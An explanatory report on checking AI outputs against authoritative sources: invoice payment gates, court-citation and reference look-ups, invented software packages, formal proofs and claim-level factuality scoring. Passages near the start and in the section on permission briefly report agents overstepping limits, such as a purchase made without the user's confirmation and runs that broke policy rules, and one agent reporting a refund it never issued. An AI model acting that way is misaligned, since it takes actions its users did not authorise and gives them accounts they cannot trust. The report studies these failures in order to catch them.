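# Checking AI outputs against authoritative sources, and the limits of confidence thresholds

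## Outputs, authorities, scores and gates

An output of an AI system is anything the system produces for someone to rely on, such as an answer to a question, a summary of a file, or an action like issuing a refund. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so people have reason to check an output before using it. They can compare it with a source that does not depend on the model, such as a register, a document or a test. They can also assign it a number, called a confidence score, and act on the output if the score is high enough.

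Testing matters more with agents, which are LLMs that can act through software tools as well as write. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, point out that an agent allowed to change a company's records can do more than give a wrong answer. It may complete the wrong transaction, or report a refund that it never issued. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list real failures, including a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

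### One invoice, two questions

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent in a company's accounts department reads a supplier's invoice, proposes to pay £5,000 into the bank account printed on it, and reports 98% confidence that the payment is correct.

To find out whether a payment's supplier, bank account and amount match the records, a clerk can open the purchase order and run a check with the bank, which will settle most of the question. Finding out how often payments that the agent scores at 98% are correct requires a large group of payments with known outcomes, and can't be done by examining a single invoice. Even if exactly 98 in 100 of those payments are correct, two in every hundred go wrong, and nobody can tell from the score whether a particular payment is one of them.

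### Claims and the sources that settle them

A claim is a single statement in an output that can be true or false. The proposal to pay £5,000 depends on several claims: that the company ordered the goods, that they arrived, that the price was £5,000, that nobody has already paid the invoice, and that the account belongs to the supplier. It is useful to check these separately, because different claims need different sources and one false claim is enough to make the payment wrong.

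Ground truth is the answer that a checker treats as correct. For the amount, it might be the price in the purchase order. This answer can itself be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, but used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. If an agent confidently solves a task whose answer key is wrong, its correct answer is marked as an error and the agent looks overconfident.

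An external authority is a source outside the model that people accept as settling a given kind of claim. NIST's *Authoritative Source*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines an authoritative source for identity checks as an entity with access to accurate information from the issuing body, or verified copies of it, so that the checker can have high confidence in its confirmation. The entry adds that agencies often choose their authoritative sources by policy decision before using them. A company checking invoices must likewise decide in advance which source settles the price and which settles the bank account.

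The authority is often a system of record, the database that an organisation treats as the official source for a fact. A company's purchasing database might be the system of record for what it ordered, but a spreadsheet copied from that database last month would not be, even if the two usually agree.

Accounts departments worked this way long before there were agents. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* sets out a typical rule that the purchasing, receipt and invoice information must agree before the university pays for goods bought on a purchase order. The UK has a separate authority for bank account details, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the recipient's name with the account number and sort code when someone starts a payment. Banks and other payment firms complete more than 2 million of these checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance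 report on Specific Direction 17* (2025).

UK Finance's *Confirmation of Payee* describes four responses the service can return: match, close match, no match and unavailable. A close match comes with the account holder's actual name, so the payer can correct the details. "Unavailable" can mean a timeout, an opt-out, an account that does not exist, or a bank that has not joined. It neither confirms nor rejects the name, so a gate needs a rule for it. A match ties a name to an account but does not show whether the company owes that payee £5,000.

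### What 98% can mean

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an output is to be correct. An LLM builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given the ones before. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of the quantities involved is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Somebody has to construct that number, for instance by prompting the model for one, as in the invoice example, or by training a separate predictor on answers already marked right or wrong.

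How useful a confidence score is depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct, so about 98% of all payments scored 98% should be correct. They discriminate if they rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, so that a forged invoice tends to score lower than a genuine one.

A score can be well calibrated without separating good cases from bad ones. Suppose that 98 of every 100 invoices a company receives are sound and the other two are forged. An agent that gives every invoice 98% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the company identify the forgeries. Alves and Vermeersch make the general point that a model has no calibration error but carries no information if it always predicts the average success rate. The reverse failure is less serious. If an agent gives sound invoices 60% and forged ones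 40%, the percentages are badly off, but a clerk could still separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 50%.

### Gates and thresholds

A gate is the step that releases or stops an output, and the threshold is the lowest score at which the gate releases it. The £5,000 payment goes out if the threshold is 95% but waits for a person if it is 99%. Abstention means declining to act or passing the case to someone else.

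Any threshold produces two numbers that should be read together. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the gate releases without review, and selective accuracy is the share of released outputs that are correct. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formal version. A selector g assigns each input x either 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain). Coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, and selective risk is the average loss over the cases where g(x) = 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective accuracy is one minus selective risk.

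In an invented example, the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 940 are correct. The gate releases 800, of which 784 are correct, so coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 98%. The company sends 16 wrong payments, and a clerk gets the remaining 200, including the other 44 wrong ones.

Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy but reduces coverage, the share of answers released. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the resulting accuracy–coverage curve, which traces both numbers as the threshold moves. Alves and Vermeersch had a small model answer questions, mostly about passages of text it had been given, and it got 81% right. They then trained a score on the model's internal state. At a threshold of 0.53, 62% of the answers were released, and 95% of those were correct. These percentages come from one small model on mostly one dataset, so they may not carry over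 to invoices. A threshold is a cut-off on the score's own scale, so the accuracy it delivers has to be measured, as the difference between 0.53 and 95% shows.

In that experiment, the gate had two possible outcomes, acting on the answer or sending it to a reviewer. In this report, an enforcement decision has four. The company can allow the payment, hold it until a missing delivery receipt arrives, escalate it to a finance officer, or block it.

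### True, supported, permitted

People often confuse three properties of an output. A claim is true if it matches the facts. It is supported if a given source backs it. An action is permitted if no applicable rule forbids it and any required approval is in place.

Researchers have not always distinguished between whether a claim is true and whether a source supports it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source supplied and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but it reports that other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. The distinction is useful because a clerk can see what an invoice supports in seconds, but may need to make a phone call to find out what the company actually owes.

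Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a usable test of support. A source passage P supports a statement s if a typical reader would affirm "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own, with a time attached. "They are owed £5,000" fails because "they" is unidentified, and "The invoice is unpaid" needs a date because it may stop being true. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly do not judge factual truth, which would require separately assessing the source's quality.

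Permission differs again because it is a property of the action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes typical rules for agents: deny money transfers above a set amount, restrict the agent to a list of tools, or require the user's consent before any deletion. Such a rule depends on the pending action and perhaps a record of something earlier in the session. A £10,000 limit allows the £5,000 payment whether or not the company owes the money.

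The invoice can come apart in each of these ways. In the table, the agent's spending limit is £10,000 unless the case states otherwise.

| Invented case | Claim true? | Supported by the invoice? | Payment permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice, and the agent copies it faithfully | No | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice omits the account number, and the agent fills in the right one | Yes | No | Yes |
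| Every detail is right, but the agent's limit is £2,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent misreads £500 as £5,000 | No | No | Yes |

Experiments with agents show the same separation. Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce gave agents 555 customer-service and business tasks on synthetic records. An agent passed a task only if it passed every check declared for that task. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. So in roughly a quarter of these trials, the agent respected the prohibitions but still failed the task.

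An agent can also complete its task while breaking a rule. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) examined 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and found a policy violation in 71 of them, including 41 in banking tasks. In 26 of the 71, the forbidden step was the change the user had asked for. How often successful runs break rules depends heavily on how the benchmark defines success. On a set of airline tasks, where success meant that the final database matched the expected one, only 1 of 152 successful runs in one batch broke a rule, because a forbidden change usually meant the database no longer matched.

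Rules can also require correctness, in which case the categories overlap. Rabanser and colleagues measured compliance separately from task success, but one of their constraints required charges and refunds to be for the right amount. Their LLM judge found that this was the most commonly violated constraint across the models they tested on τ-bench.

### Testing before release and checking in use

Before release, a developer can run the agent on labelled cases, for which the right answer is already recorded. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed inspection. Only a check of the final records caught the error, because the task included the expected loyalty balance of 155 points and the customer had 310.

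In live use there is usually no such entry to compare with. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that "a benchmark oracle is not a runtime verifier", where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct result in a test. Benchmarks inspect the state of the system with privileges that a deployed checker may lack. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature survey. According to Mondaq's summary of the findings, *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, one obstacle is that reliable ground truth is often unavailable at scale in live operation. In the invoice example, the error may be discovered only a month later, when the real supplier calls to ask where the payment is.

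Developers can also use labelled cases to measure how well the gate works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* expresses the probability of a false acceptance as the probability that the output is wrong times the probability that the checker accepts a wrong output. In the invented batch of 1,000 payments, 60 proposed payments (6%) were wrong and the gate let through 16 of them, which is about 27% of the wrong ones and 1.6% of the whole batch. The 27% is a better measure of the gate than its overall accuracy, because a gate that released everything would be right on 94% of the payments and stop none of the bad ones.

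Some checks before release need no labelled cases. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tools that analyse a fixed workflow and prove that every run of it has a given property, such as that no payment goes out before an approval step. The proof covers only the workflow analysed. When an agent plans as it goes, a tool can instead check each action just before it happens, and one system in the survey does this in milliseconds per rule.

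Checks made while the system is in use therefore rely on whatever information is available at the time. An external authority can settle some claims about the current payment. A score is based on earlier labelled payments, on the assumption that today's invoices resemble them. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

### From claim to decision

Suppose a fraudster has altered the account number on the £5,000 invoice. The agent's proposal is first split into its claims: the order, the delivery, the price, the absence of an earlier payment, and the account. Each claim is then checked against the source the company has chosen for it. The purchasing database confirms the order and the price, the receiving department has logged the goods, and the payment ledger shows no earlier payment. But Confirmation of Payee returns "no match" for the account.

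Next, the payment passes the rules because it is under the agent's limit and goes to an approved supplier. Its score is 98%, above the company's threshold of 95%, so a gate that checked only the score would approve the payment.

A gate that also takes in the checks can use the bank's response about this account, which the agent didn't have when it produced its 98%. For a "no match", UK Finance advises contacting the person or organisation being paid and being wary of anyone who says to ignore the warning. The company holds the payment, and a clerk calls the supplier on the number in the company's own files, because the fraudster may also have changed the phone number on the invoice.

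## Exact checks against registers, records, rules and running code

Confirmation of Payee is an example of a look-up, a check in which software finds one record in a register and compares it with what someone has written. Software can also look up citations to court cases, which are a good example because lawyers write them in a fixed form. "576 U.S. 644" means volume 576 of the United States Reports at page 644, where the Supreme Court's decision in Obergefell v. Hodges begins.

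### A look-up, step by step

Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The nonprofit's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a tool that looks up case citations in the database. Suppose an AI-drafted brief cites "Obergefell v. Hodges, 576 US 644".

1. Extract a typed field. The software finds the citation in the text and splits it into a volume (576), a series (US) and a page (644). "Typed" means that each piece has a known kind, so 576 can't be confused with a year.
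2. Normalise it. The software changes "US" to the standard abbreviation, "U.S."
3. Resolve it to an identifier. The citation must point to a single record. "1 H. 150" doesn't, because "H." can stand for three different series, and two of them have a case at that volume and page.
4. Query the authority. The software searches CourtListener, which holds about 18 million citations.
5. Compare attributes. CourtListener returns the name of the case it found, and the user's software can compare that with the name in the brief.
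6. Return one of four results.

| Result | What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The software found the record, and its details agree | Go on to any further checks |
| Mismatch | The software found the record, but a detail differs | Correct the citation or reject it |
| Not found | The query ran, and the database has no such record | Search elsewhere, and treat the citation as suspect |
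| Source unavailable | The query didn't run or didn't finish | Hold the citation and try again |

Free Law Project's tool returns status code 200 if it finds the citation, 404 if it doesn't, and 300 if several cases fit. A 200 alone is not a match as the table defines it, because the tool searches by volume, series and page. A brief could put an invented case name in front of a real citation, and the tool would still return a 200. Only the comparison in step 5 would expose the invented name. After a 300, the software goes back to step 3, where the case name may help it choose between the candidates.

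Checks should distinguish "not found" from "source unavailable". The tool looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest 429, meaning it hasn't searched for them. If a brief has 300 citations and the user's software treats every code other than 200 as a fake, it will label 50 citations fake without their having been looked up. Software that treats a 404 as a technical fault and lets the citation through will miss the fabrications the check was meant to catch. Retrying helps after an outage, but not when the case is missing. Confirmation of Payee uses "unavailable" for both situations, so the payer can't tell whether to try again later or be concerned about the payment.

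### Four levels of citation check

A brief filed today might cite Roe v. Wade, 410 U.S. 113 (1973), for a constitutional right to abortion. A look-up would return a match, because the case exists and the citation is accurate. The Supreme Court did recognise that right in Roe, but it overruled the decision in 2022, so the brief would rely on law that no longer holds.

| Level | What settles it | Can a register of cases settle it? |
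|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A search by citation | Yes, if the register covers that court |
| Its details are right | A comparison of name, court, date and page | Mostly, but page references need the official page numbers |
| It supports the point | The text of the opinion | No |
| It is still good law | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated the case | Only if the register also records later decisions about the case |

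*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes similar limits for Free Law Project's own tools. The look-up shows that a case exists and where to read it, but a person has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point. Commercial citators have covered the fourth level for decades, but they require paid subscriptions, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. A citator also can't replace reading, because a later court may overrule a case on only one point.

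An experiment at Princeton shows that some citation errors are harder to catch than others. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors planted in them. Most of the excerpts came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used AI widely. The researchers let GPT-5, a model from 2025, search legal databases and the web for the errors. It caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of the wrong case names, 84.0% of the cases cited for something they did not hold, and 82.6% of the inexact quotations.

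The agent did worst on page references, catching only 18.2% of the wrong ones, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A better model wouldn't fix this without access to those numbers.

A checker must also avoid false alarms. *Legal Hallucination*, the paper behind the Princeton post, reports that the agent's overall recall, the share of errors it caught, was 82.8% and its F1 score was 60.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of warnings that are correct. If both figures describe the same set of decisions, precision was about 48%, so roughly half of the warnings were false alarms. The agent averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt, far more work than a single database query.

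LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented AI errors in court documents. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster* (2026) reports that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Software that only checked whether each case exists would therefore have missed close to half of the errors.

Judges draw the same distinction when they decide on punishment. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, in which a New York federal court fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. The court counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location she cited and had nothing to do with her point. It did not count wrong page numbers, wrong names or even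 completely mischaracterised holdings, although it called the mischaracterisations grossly misleading.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

A hallucination is false content that an LLM presents as fact. The best-known legal example is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in which two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six non-existent decisions from ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court challenged the lawyers, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

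Counsel in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case, also used AI to check AI output. He put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist. Looking up each case would have exposed all 14. After two more filings with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October 2026 she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

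Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main count of such cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had counted 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that a separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

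Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The level is still high, and Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

These figures count court decisions, which come some time after the filings. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so filings that nobody caught are missing. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, told the Los Angeles Times that he suspects many more are never noticed (*How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026). The figures therefore don't measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case.

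Courts mostly make the person who files responsible for checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one southern US state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording clearly covers the first two levels of the citation check. In Flycatcher, the judge objected to counsel's refusal to verify the AI's results, and wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research and drafting.

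The duty to verify citations can extend to the other side and to the court. In a custody dispute that the Los Angeles Times describes, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm copied them into a draft order, and a judge signed it. A California appellate judge responded that the court and the parties must verify the citations in all orders.

### Fabricated references in scientific papers

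Scientific references are harder to look up than court cases. They can point to journals, books, reports or web pages in any language, and no register lists them all. A reference missing from a database may be fake, or it may cite a real work that nobody has indexed or garble the title of one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, show how much the number of references that appear invented depends on the look-up. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers by searching for each title in two large scholarly databases. The first pass matched 95.1%, so treating "not found" as "invented" at that point would have labelled more than 5 million references as invented. They then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracted the titles again more carefully, which cut it to 1.54%. Finally,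 they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Even then, Zhao and colleagues estimated only the overall rate of hallucinated references and did not call any particular unmatched reference a fake. Some references had gone unmatched before LLMs existed, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references across four collections in 2025.

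Researchers at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

In October the same team published an audit of fabricated references in 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026, according to the university's release, carried by Business News This Week as *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The audit covered only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, so it missed any fabricated reference without one.

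The two approaches produce very different counts. For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, about twice what the Columbia team found in more than three years of biomedical papers. The Columbia counts are closer to a minimum because they include only specific references that a search failed to find. The larger estimate depends on assuming that only LLMs raised the rate of unmatched references after 2022. Some evidence supports this assumption, since the rate rose most in fields where the writing shows more signs of LLM use, but the correlation is moderate (0.44).

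Manual review shows how reliable a flag is. In the October audit, two experts examined 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30, about 6%, though its standard was conservative and some of the other 434 may also be fabricated. Still, a journal that automatically rejected every paper with an unmatched reference would turn away honest authors, and a worse look-up would turn away more of them.

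Existing review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Severe penalties are rare. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a researcher who was banned from publishing for three years after errors turned up in 17 of a paper's roughly 40 references, but journals had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers in Columbia's October audit by the time the audit ended. The Columbia team recommends that journals check references automatically at submission and screen papers they have already published.

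The newest models may invent fewer references. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated references, though some models still did. But in a September 2026 preprint, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, the models fabricated 55% of the medical references requested, according to the Columbia release. The tasks and models differ, so both results can be right. Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audits, also cautions that authors don't always use the newest models, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

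If invented references become rarer, a "not found" result will be weaker evidence of fabrication. The number of real but unindexed works stays about the same, so such works will make up a larger share of the unmatched references.

### Invented software packages

Programmers often use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code installed by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An LLM that writes code may include a package that does not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models and reported that the problem of invented package names had weakened by September 2026 but not disappeared.

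A look-up catches an invented package name as easily as an invented case, but only until someone registers the name. Suppose an agent writes a script for reading invoices and tells the company to install a package called "invoice-reader-uk", which doesn't exist. A query to PyPI returns "not found", so nobody installs it. But anyone with an account can register an unused name on PyPI. If an attacker uploads malicious code under that name, the same query finds a record and the existence check passes.

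An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, collect the invented package names that recur and register them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs.

A safer check can cover who published the package, when it first appeared and whether the project's own website links to it, as well as its name. A company can also keep its own list of approved packages, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version, and block everything else. An attacker who registers a name on PyPI can't add it to the company's list.

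An existence check is therefore only as reliable as the controls on who can add entries. Case databases are safer than PyPI because their entries come from courts, although the custody case shows that a fake citation can end up in a genuine order. Scientific search engines are more exposed to false entries. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This avoids rejecting real works that nobody has indexed, but it would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied.

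### Calculators, rules, tests and proofs

For some claims, the authority is a program that works out the answer. Suppose the £5,000 invoice is for 40 chairs at £125 each. A calculator confirms the total exactly, but if only 30 chairs arrived, the company will still overpay unless someone checks the quantity against the delivery record.

A schema lists the fields that a document must contain and the form each must take. For instance, the amount must be a positive number and the date must exist in the calendar. Some fields also have a built-in test, such as the two check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN). Software moves the IBAN's first four characters to the end, replaces the letters with numbers (A becomes 10, B becomes 11) and divides the result by 97. The remainder for a valid IBAN is 1, and changing any single digit changes the remainder. The test therefore catches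 single-digit typing errors without a query to the bank, but it also accepts the number of a real account that belongs to a fraudster.

Business rules compare fields with each other or with earlier records, as in "never pay the same supplier twice for the same invoice number". Software applies such a rule the same way every time, which is a big advantage over asking a second LLM whether the payment looks like a duplicate. The software still has to normalise the invoice numbers first, as it would for a look-up, because a literal comparison treats "INV-1043" and "INV 1043" as different invoices. It also can't enforce a policy like "pay only reasonable expenses" until someone defines exactly what counts as reasonable.

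Developers can check a claim about what a piece of code does by running it. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected results. A failed test shows that the code disagrees with the expected result, though the expected result may itself be wrong. A pass covers only the inputs that the developers tried. Suppose a supplier gives a 2% discount for payment within 10 days, and an agent writes code to calculate it. Tests for day 5 and day 20 would both pass even if the code wrongly left out the discount on day 10.

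A proof can cover every possible input. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a person or an LLM writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel applies fixed rules, so a valid proof counts just as much when an unreliable model wrote it. But authors can add their own assumptions or leave gaps that Lean flags with a warning, so users should check that the proof has neither.

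The kernel certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the claim the author had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that an agent never exceeds its budget, and writes the theorem "budget minus spending is at least zero". If both amounts are natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger number from a smaller one as zero. With a budget of £10,000 and spending of £12,000, the remainder is zero. The theorem therefore holds however much the agent spends, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

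The fix is to state the theorem as "spending is at most the budget", which the programmer can prove only if the code enforces the limit. But the kernel can't detect that the first version needed fixing, because the intended claim appears nowhere in the formal text. A person who understands both the notation and the company's policy has to compare the theorem with the policy.

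## Checking free text against retrieved evidence

Exact checks work on things with a fixed form, such as a citation, an account number or a theorem. But most LLM output is ordinary prose, and a sentence about a company's history has no identifier to look up. Researchers usually check prose in three stages. First, an LLM splits the text into separate claims. Then a search engine or database retrieves evidence for each claim. Finally, a judge, usually another LLM, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

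Suppose the company from the invoice example asks an AI system for a note on a new supplier, and the note includes this invented sentence: "The firm opened in Leeds in 1998 and made chairs for the city council until 2021."

| Claim | Evidence that the search found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The firm opened in Leeds | A newspaper profile describes the founder's first workshop, in Leeds | Supported |
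| The firm opened in 1998 | The same profile gives the opening year as 2003 | Contradicted |
| The firm made chairs for the city council until 2021 | A council page lists the firm as a supplier in 2019 but gives no end date | Not settled |

A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide the fact that only one part of it is known to be wrong.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for later methods in *FActScore* (2023). They asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a second group checked each fact against Wikipedia. Splitting sentences matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

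A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. The score measures support by a chosen source, which need not be Wikipedia. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to questions about British public services, using text from the government website gov.uk as the source.

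The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Biographies and Wikipedia fit them fairly well, but a note on a supplier doesn't, because a wrong bank account matters much more than a wrong opening year.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. They found that the model doing the checking needs retrieved evidence. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it estimated a score of 82.1%, almost twice the human figure of 42.5%. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

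SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), was meant for subjects beyond biography. It replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds two steps before the search. One replaces vague words in each claim, such as "he", and the other drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. These steps are slow. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4.

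Song and colleagues also objected that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable. An explanation of beetroot might compare its red pigment to a superhero's cape, and both methods could count the comparison as a claim that needs evidence. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it. The extractor receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge up to ten results.

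Annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, and the filter might have removed some of the claims that the annotators disliked. Later work has mostly tried to make the method more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025), for example, merges VeriScore's separate stages.

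### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the share of claims with support:

P = S / T

Precision alone rewards short answers, since a model that states one safe fact scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a form of recall. They choose a number K of supported facts that a full answer should contain, and give partial credit below it:

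R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1 at K is the harmonic mean of the two, and is zero if S is zero:

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

Suppose the note on the supplier has 20 claims, the evidence supports 15 of them, and K is 25. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1@K is 0.67. A note that makes just one claim, which the evidence supports, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.04, so its F1@K is 0.08.

The weak point is K, which VeriScore sets to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, so a model's score depends partly on the other models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) scored one model's biographies with several values of K. The same biographies had an F1@K of 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. *HalluLens* (2025) lists a larger drop for GPT-4 Turbo on another benchmark, from 95.0 with K at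 64 to 66.4 with K at 178.

Recall up to K also counts facts regardless of whether the reader needs them. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead extracted a list of facts from retrieved documents, had an LLM rate each fact's importance, and measured how many the answer covered. On biographies, six models covered between 3.0% and 10.9% of the listed facts. This measure is closer to the usual meaning of "recall", but the retrieved documents limit how good the list can be.

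F1@K is also a poor measure for a gate because a refusal contains no supported claims and so scores zero. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an abstention method cut the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 65.6 to 30.2 across five benchmarks. For a company that would rather have no note than a wrong one, coverage and precision on the released notes are more useful.

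### Errors at each stage

The first stage, splitting the text into claims, can lose context. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be searched reliably because it doesn't name him. Splitting can also correct a mistake by accident. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with a false birth date for Flaherty. If the splitter writes the correct date, the judge will approve a claim that the text never made. Huang proposes checking that the claims together cover the original text and that the original text supports each of them.

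Some sentences can't be split into separate claims without changing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. "Johnson faced impeachment" and "impeachment is for serious misconduct" could both be true even if the precedent came from somewhere else. The split can also change from run to run: when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

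A relevance filter can drop important claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance step removed checkable claims. In the supplier note, a filter might discard "the firm changed its bank details last month" as irrelevant to the company's question about the firm's history, even though it could be the most important sentence in the note.

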